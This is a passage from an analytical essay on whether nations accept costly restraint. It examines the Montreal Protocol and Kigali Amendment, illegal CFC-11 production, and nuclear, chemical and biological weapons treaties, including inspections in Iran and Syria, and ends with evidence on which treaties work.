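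Another kind of evidence comes from laboratory games, in which each player typically receives some money and decides how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. Many players contribute, though they often give less when others give less. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, credits such games with improving the understanding of cooperation, but they greatly simplify climate politics. In most of them, the player who decides on a contribution also pays it. Games that leave out coal companies also can't test whether those companies hold back climate policy more than free riding does.

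### The steelworks and the coal mine

If organised industries block policies that would benefit their own country, the obstacle is those industries' interests rather than the national interest. The argument's second premise was that governments answer to people who live in their country now, but distributive conflict suggests that they answer to the best organised of those people. This makes too little restraint more likely, since a government may refuse even emissions cuts that would benefit its own country. It also makes the outcome depend on which domestic groups are winning, so a country's refusal in one decade is weak evidence that it can never accept restraint.

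Domestic conflict and foreign competition often overlap. A steelmaker may drop its objection to a carbon price if a treaty also charges foreign steelmakers. A coal company loses from any serious climate policy, and loses most if every country adopts it, because its foreign customers disappear too. A treaty against free riding could therefore win over the steelmaker but make the coal company fight harder. In the shipping talks, shipowners asked for worldwide rules while oil producers led the opposition.

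A government can try to reduce opposition to climate policy by compensating those who lose from it. When Germany legislated in 2020 to close its coal power stations by 2038, it promised up to €40 billion to the coal regions and more than €4 billion to the companies. A government can also create industries that gain from the policy and will defend it, but this doesn't always work. Most of the factories that benefited from America's clean-energy law of 2022 were planned for Republican districts, yet Republicans in Congress voted in 2025 to end many of its tax credits early.

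Free riding would still matter in a country that had compensated its miners and closed its mines. The country would no longer lose the $50 million a year that the mines had cost it. But its government would still have no selfish reason to spend $60 on cleaner steel when its own people would get only $20 of the $200 benefit and foreigners would get the rest.

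## Why did the ozone agreement succeed?

People who think governments can protect the whole planet usually point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Under this treaty, governments have ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The harm crossed borders, and much of it would have fallen on people not yet born. Preventing it meant closing a profitable line of business, yet every country has joined.

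The treaty refutes the strong version of the argument only if it required a real sacrifice. If every country expected to be better off as a member, the treaty is evidence only that governments can cooperate when it is in each country's interest.

### What CFCs do

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came into use in the 1930s as a safer fluid for refrigerators, and manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, foam and above all spray cans. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains how they destroy ozone. CFCs are so stable that they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades. When they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone again and again without being used up.

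The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina described this process in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, and people began to call the thin region the ozone hole.

### How the treaty works

The original protocol required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998. From 1992, they also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. Officials can count these quantities at factories and ports, which is much easier than measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.

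Poorer countries received later deadlines. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a set level for ten years, and then had ten more years to halve it. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. For example, if a refrigerator factory in India needs new machinery to work without CFCs, the fund can pay for it.

Members may not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, or import products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries.

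The first cuts were too small to save the ozone layer, but members had made them easy to tighten. A two-thirds vote of the members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, if it includes majorities of both the rich and the poorer countries. The new schedule then binds every member without further ratification. In practice members have always reached consensus, but a few objectors can't block a decision as they can at a climate COP. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline for rich countries forward by four years, to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

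### What has it achieved?

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

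The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex kept the air over Antarctica cold. It covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The same report puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s.

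An exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found much larger emissions. According to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026), the study projected that 3.6% would escape between 2024 and 2100, which could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

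CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. The 2022 assessment estimated that phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals would avoid 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century. It assumed that without the treaty their use would have kept growing by 3% or more a year, which is an extreme case, but the effect is still large on more cautious assumptions. Guus Velders and colleagues calculated in 2007 that by 2010 the ozone treaty would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by five or six times as much as Kyoto's first round of caps was meant to.

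### Who was making CFC-11?

By 2010 every member had promised to stop making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, and governments were reporting almost no production. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported that someone was still making it. Since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Other measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

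The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues reported that concentrations of the gas at monitoring stations on islands in South Korea and Japan jumped when the wind came from eastern China. By running weather models backwards from each jump, they estimated that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was roughly half of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, partly because few stations monitor the air in other regions.

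The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen almost to their earlier level.

The companies that cheated were trying to save money. Their government had not abandoned the treaty, and it acted once scientists published the evidence. But the treaty's own reporting system had missed the cheating, and the monitoring stations that detected it happened to be downwind. In November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, and measures against illegal trade, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they failed to agree on either.

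### What the United States stood to gain

The American law professor Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States supported the ozone treaty and rejected Kyoto because of its own costs and benefits in each case. His figures for Montreal, in 1985 dollars, come from an estimate the Environmental Protection Agency made at the time. His figures for Kyoto come from work by Nordhaus and fellow economist Joseph Boyer.

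| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, if every member complies | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal's cuts, if only the United States makes them | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, if every member complies | 12 | 325 | –313 |

In the ten-country example, a country that cut alone paid $50 and got back $20. By the agency's estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on ozone, even if no other country had acted. The benefits would have exceeded the cost even if the agency had overstated them tenfold. Cuts by other countries would have brought the United States another $2,200 billion at no extra cost, so it also had a strong reason to press them to join.

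Sunstein has evidence that such calculations affected the decision. In 1987 the environmental agency wanted deep cuts, but the White House budget office opposed them. A study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the cuts would cost.

These estimates counted only Americans, but they extended well over a century ahead. The environmental agency projected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs, and about 200,000 if countries halved them. Its officials also used a low discount rate, so the American government gave real weight to distant deaths even under Ronald Reagan, who generally opposed regulation.

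American cuts alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The agency expected the ozone layer to thin by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, and by 10.4% if only the United States acted. By 2100, the expected losses were 50% without controls and 49% with American cuts alone, because other countries' emissions would have grown so much. Protecting Americans in the long run therefore required other countries to cut their emissions too.

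Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected that Sunstein underestimates how much broader the climate problem is, since far more activities cause it and the remedies must go much deeper. That is true, but the difference in breadth also helps explain the cost gap in the table. By contrast, a small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs.

### Did the treaty cause the cuts?

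Other writers give more credit to those companies. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dismissed their link to ozone loss as "purely speculative" in the 1970s. In 1986, after American companies had made progress on substitutes, DuPont supported an international freeze on emissions. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a worldwide rule would create customers for the replacements. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret. In Britain, where Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) exported large amounts of CFCs, the government resisted strict controls.

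This fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view that policy depends on which domestic groups gain and lose. But the treaty was stricter than American industry wanted, requiring a 50% cut when industry had argued for a freeze. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had adopted the treaty. ICI, too, came to see substitutes as a commercial opportunity after it had lost the argument. Regulation helped to create the business interest that later supported stricter regulation.

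James Murdoch and Todd Sandler questioned in 1997 whether the treaty had caused the early cuts in CFC emissions. They examined emissions between 1986 and 1989, when the treaty was only just entering into force. Many countries had already cut by more than it required, and richer countries had generally cut more. One would expect this pattern if each country was acting in its own interest, so Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty had largely formalized cuts that governments were willing to make anyway.

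Their evidence covers the easiest cuts in CFC use. Much of the early reduction came from spray cans, where CFCs had cheap alternatives. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, at little cost. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and in the cleaning of electronic parts was harder and mostly came later. Sunstein adds that the negotiations may themselves have prompted some of the early cuts, since a company that expected a treaty in 1987 had reason to start changing its products before the treaty took effect.

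Voluntary cuts also can't explain why poorer countries joined, since their use of CFCs was growing. Sunstein notes that these countries had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. China and India stayed out in 1987, pointing out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90% of its CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed to pay for the switch away from CFCs.

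Barrett, whose model of self-enforcing treaties allowed so few members, puts more weight on the trade restrictions. Without them, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold to everyone else. Under the restrictions, outsiders lost customers each time a country joined. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and refrigerators, had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, largely to protect its trade. It is hard to tell how many other countries joined for the same reason. Once nearly every country was a member, there were few left to apply the restrictions to.

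These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different countries. The benefit to its own citizens was probably enough to persuade the United States. South Korea wanted to protect its exports, and China and India wanted money and time to comply.

### A treaty for the climate

Hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and by 2016 the world's use of them was growing by 10–15% a year. That year, members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which adds HFCs to the treaty. The amendment is a harder test of cooperation, because American voters' skin is not better protected when other countries stop using HFCs. The main benefit is a cooler climate, which every country shares.

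Rich countries must cut their production and consumption of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most poorer countries must cut theirs by 80% by 2045, and a smaller group, including India and several Gulf states, by 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the amendment and that almost all have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The amendment should avoid about 0.1°C of warming by the middle of the century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

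China, India and the United States have all joined. The US Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, although it had voted 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto. In December 2020, Donald Trump had already signed a large spending bill that included a law to cut HFCs. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members doesn't begin until 2033, so countries joined well before it could hurt them, though some may have anticipated it.

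As with CFCs, restraint was cheap and some powerful companies stood to gain from it. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, held patents on the replacements and lobbied for the amendment. Sunstein's account of ozone, in which the health benefits to Americans justified acting alone, doesn't cover this case. Low cost and support from domestic industry seem to have been enough.

Members have been less generous with money. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years, and the EIA estimated that it would need at least $1.23 billion for the next three, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

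HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant, and factories are supposed to destroy it. Atmospheric measurements imply that factories release much more of it than governments report. Members responded by encouraging one another to share data voluntarily and asking scientists for further analysis.

### Was there a sacrifice?

The Montreal Protocol required little sacrifice. The United States expected to gain many times what it spent, and poorer countries received compensation. The treaty therefore doesn't refute the strong version of the argument, but it does refute the looser claim that governments will not act together against a harm that is global, distant and scientifically uncertain.

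Protecting the ozone layer was in countries' own interest partly by luck, since ozone loss causes skin cancer, which voters feared, and substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheap. But negotiators also gave South Korea, China and India more reason to give up CFCs by offering them access to markets or money through the treaty.

The agreement worked more slowly on methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, because restricting it hurt an American industry. Strawberry and tomato growers used it to sterilise soil and said they had no good replacement. Rich countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions then shrank, and the growers had to give up nearly all of their use, about ten years later than the treaty had intended.

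## Have agreements on dangerous technologies held?

Most countries lost little by giving up CFCs. Weapons seem harder to give up, because a state that does so may end up weaker than a rival that keeps them. Three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cover nearly every country, and each restricts a technology that also has civilian uses.

National advantage includes both power and income, and a treaty can require countries to give up a lot of one and almost none of the other. A ban on nerve gas, for example, sacrifices little income because few companies make money from it. Much of the pressure to keep burning coal or building AI is commercial, so a treaty in which countries gave up only military power is weaker evidence that they would limit carbon or AI than it first appears.

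### The nuclear bargain

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that 10 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four had them at the time. More than sixty years later, nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026).

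The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Nearly every country belongs to it, though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. It accepts nuclear weapons only in the five countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate on disarmament.

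Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons gave up little income by joining. Japan, West Germany and South Korea all built large nuclear power industries as members. During the negotiations, West German and Japanese officials had worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that companies in the nuclear-armed states would gain an advantage because nobody would inspect them. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open America's civil nuclear plants to the same inspectors.

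The loss of military power was more serious, but many members had a substitute for the bomb or needed it less than it seems. American allies could rely on American weapons. In the 1970s the United States also pressed two allies that depended on it for their defence, South Korea and Taiwan, to abandon secret work on a bomb.

Other countries wanted a bomb mainly because a neighbour might get one. Around 1990 Argentina and Brazil both gave up programmes that could have led to weapons, and they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina had little use for a bomb as long as Brazil had none, so a promise that each could check was nearly enough. In the ten-country example, by contrast, each country did better by abstaining, whatever the others did. Coal also differs from the bomb, because a coal power station earns money whether or not the neighbours have one.

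It is hard to tell how much of this restraint the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused, because the countries least interested in a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. Sweden, for example, had done weapons research since the 1940s but was already winding it down when it signed. Kennedy's estimate of how many countries might get the bomb was also meant as a warning to win support for arms control, rather than as a careful forecast. It is similarly hard to tell how much of the early cuts in CFCs resulted from a treaty.

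Staying out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited India's access to nuclear technology, and commercial interests later helped to loosen those limits. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the countries that sold nuclear technology began to restrict what it could buy. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from their rules, although it still hadn't joined the treaty. American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors.

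### How to audit uranium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. Its basic method is like a warehouse audit. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg at the end. The government has to explain any shortfall too large to be a measurement error.

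An audit can't find a plant that the government never declared. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a large secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the country lost the 1991 Gulf War. Most members have since accepted a stricter protocol, which also lets inspectors visit undeclared sites.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compared five security agreements to draw lessons for AI, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish a violation, only report it to its members and the UN Security Council. Such reports may achieve little, as North Korea's case shows. In 1992 inspectors' samples revealed that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of UN sanctions have not persuaded it to give up its weapons.

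### Iran's missing stockpile

Iran joined the NPT in 1970 and later began a secret weapons programme, parts of which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002. After years of sanctions, it agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment and allow extensive inspections in return for other countries lifting sanctions. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept to the deal at first. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then broke more and more of the limits as American sanctions tightened. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht still rates the deal well above most other efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The deal dealt with one danger from one country, and China and Russia supported it.

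The Persian text of an IAEA report, in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes how inspections in Iran broke down. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. A deal to resume inspections, signed in Cairo that September, lasted ten weeks.

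Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That amount contains 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stockpile could supply about ten after further enrichment. The agency no longer knows where the stockpile is. In November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses. That finding reflects the agency's lack of access and does not prove that Iran is building a weapon.

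A second war, which began in February 2026, also damaged nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to other facilities. They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

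While inspections lasted, outsiders knew roughly how much uranium Iran had and how far it had enriched it. But two nuclear-armed states then bombed sites that Iran had opened to inspectors, and other governments may now question whether accepting inspections would protect them. The dispute over Iran also contributed to the failure of the NPT's review conference in May 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks.

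The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The treaty is still in force, and North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal.

### Missiles and battleships

The United States and Russia have also limited their own weapons. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,241 in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian. Under START I, the first of a series of treaties on long-range weapons, each side could post inspectors around the clock at certain of the other's sites, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended the last treaty, New START, the next year, citing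 Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Neither country had sacrificed income to keep these limits, since smaller arsenals cost less. Each also still had enough warheads to destroy the other.

Money was an even clearer motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap dozens of battleships, build almost no new ones for ten years, and limit their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. Leicht argues that they signed only when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need of more ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide, and the limits on their numbers held. The navies competed instead in cruisers, which had no limit on numbers until a second agreement in 1930. The treaty saved its members a great deal of money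 over fourteen years. But Japan resented its smaller share and wanted to expand by force. It gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### Why chemical companies backed a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and bans making, storing, transferring and using chemical weapons. Members had to declare any stocks they held and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They declared just over 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

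Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists. It bans nearly all work with the most dangerous, such as sarin, and requires companies to report their work with the others when it exceeds certain amounts.

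If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection* at very short notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. This power is unusually strong on paper, but no member used it in the treaty's first 25 years.

American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it would send foreign inspectors into their plants. They had helped write the inspection rules, which included safeguards for trade secrets. They had no poison gas sales worth defending, and the association with chemical weapons brought them a good deal of bad publicity. The treaty also restricts trade with countries outside it, as the ozone treaty does. The industry's trade association warned that its members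 could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

Most governments gave up little military power by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Gas is unreliable in wind and does limited harm to troops with masks and protective suits, and the United States had already decided in 1991 to give up its chemical weapons if the treaty took effect. Destroying the stocks cost the country tens of billions of dollars but did not help any competitor. The treaty is therefore poor evidence about whether a country would accept a limit that closed a profitable industry.

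### Gas in Syria

Syria's government valued chemical weapons more, and it cheated on the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. Syria joined the convention within weeks under American and Russian pressure, which averted threatened Western air strikes (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). By August 2014, an international mission had overseen the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile (Sio, *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

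Syria's declaration was false. It listed 26 sites, but the OPCW had reason to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine again in 2017 and 2018. Chlorine was especially hard to control because cities need it to clean their water.

Russia shielded Syria with its veto in the Security Council, so the OPCW's members could use only the penalties in their own treaty. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never before imposed on any country. The suspension had little visible effect. The fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 did change Syria's behaviour. The new government let inspectors establish a permanent presence, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical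 bombs and rockets. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July.

A powerful country is even harder to punish. The British government accuses Russia of poisoning people with Novichok, a nerve agent, and of systematically using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. It made these accusations most recently in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies them. Other members voted Russia off the Executive Council in 2023, but Russia remains in the treaty.

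### A germ weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, make or store germs or toxins as weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors. Since 1987 members have been supposed to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks. A support office with three full-time staff handles the paperwork.

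President Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little use for biological ones. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 1973, the year after signing it, set up a secret organisation called Biopreparat. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax, smallpox and other agents in huge quantities and prepared some for intercontinental missiles.

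In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected otherwise, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Alibek, who had helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. Without inspections, the United States had no way to convince them that its own programme had ended.

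In the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still hide "significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also feared that inspectors would expose companies' proprietary information. Both objections could be right, because the visits could have been too weak to catch a determined cheat and still intrusive enough to harm an honest company.

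Commercial secrets mattered more in the biological weapons treaty than in the chemical one. A drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe or its method of growing one, and a visiting inspector could learn such a secret from a single sample. The American pharmaceutical industry, the largest in the world, lobbied against routine visits. The United States was willing to give up germ weapons, but not to risk its companies' secrets to check that others had done so. Of the three big weapons treaties, this is the one in which economic advantage most clearly limited what governments would accept.

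The Biological Weapons Convention may have worked better than its design suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. But without inspections, nobody can say with confidence how many countries have secret programmes. The US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having them.

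### Five days left in Geneva

In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to discuss verification for the first time in 21 years. They created a working group that covers seven subjects, including science, national laws and compliance, and must finish by the end of 2026. After a session in August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

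That percentage overstates the result. The group decides by consensus, and members can take back their agreement to any paragraph if the whole text fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Even the nearly finished part on verification mostly lists topics for future discussions and would not provide for any inspections.

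The treaty's members also disagree about trade in biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help to make weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and members will meet in 2027 to consider the result. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

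### Would inspectors have caught them?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. They contrast the nuclear and chemical treaties, which give inspectors strong powers, with the biological one, under which a vast Soviet programme went undetected for years. The treaties do differ in this way, but five case studies can't separate the effect of inspections from that of other differences, such as how badly a government wanted the weapon. The next section covers studies that compare many more treaties.

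The history of detection also complicates their conclusion. Exiles exposed Iran's programme, defectors exposed the Soviet one, and Iraq's was discovered because Iraq lost a war. Inspectors discovered North Korea's themselves, but overall they have been better at following up tips than at finding hidden plants unaided. Following up tips is still valuable, because governments otherwise have no neutral way to check them.

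Agreements also have to be enforced once a violation is detected. Inspectors established what North Korea and Syria had done, but neither government stopped. The Security Council was the body that could have forced them to stop, but a single permanent member was able to block action on Syria.

The fifth agreement in the study, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, puts economic advantage most directly at stake. Its members agree on lists of exports they should control, covering weapons and *dual-use* goods, such as lasers and radio equipment, which have both civilian and military uses. A country that refuses a sale loses the money, and a competitor may take the order. The arrangement is also the least demanding of the five, because it is voluntary, each government decides how to apply the lists, and there are no inspections. Updates to the lists require consensus, and Russia, a member, has used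 this rule to obstruct them since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so other members have introduced their own controls outside the arrangement.

### Cloned babies and edited embryos

Countries have also held back from cloning people and from *heritable gene editing*, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, without any strong worldwide treaty. Negotiations on a cloning treaty failed because governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration. No cloned human is known to have been born. A European convention prohibits heritable editing, but only about thirty countries have ratified it. Most of the restraint comes from national law. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos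 and that none expressly permitted them. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Governments had little reason to compete over either technology. The procedures are unsafe, many voters find them repugnant, and a country that bans them loses almost no trade. But the commercial incentive may grow if editing becomes safe enough to sell to parents. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, said it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

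## What makes an agreement hold against national advantage?

The broadest evidence on which treaties work comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. They searched 24,096 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects and found 224. Only 82 studies, which covered 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail to combine.

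Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction, and some may have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to a rise in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which was not about children, to a fall.

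This result fits the argument about national advantage, since countries join trade treaties to earn more. But it depends a good deal on how the researchers combined the studies and on which treaties had been studied.

### How to average 53 treaties

One study may measure tonnes of a pollutant and another the number of working children, so their raw results can't be averaged together. In *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) planned to divide each effect by the usual spread between countries. Suppose a treaty cuts a pollutant by 10 kg per person, and countries typically differ by 50 kg. The standardised effect is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. A fall of 2 percentage points in child labour, where countries typically differ by 10 points, also scores 0.2.

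The published review converted the results to Z-statistics, which divide each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A 2% cut with a standard error of 1% scores 2, and so does a 20% cut with a standard error of 10%. The average therefore indicates how consistently researchers detected an effect, but little about its size. A treaty with a modest real effect can look like a failure if the data are limited, as Kyoto did when Almer and Winkler examined one country at a time.

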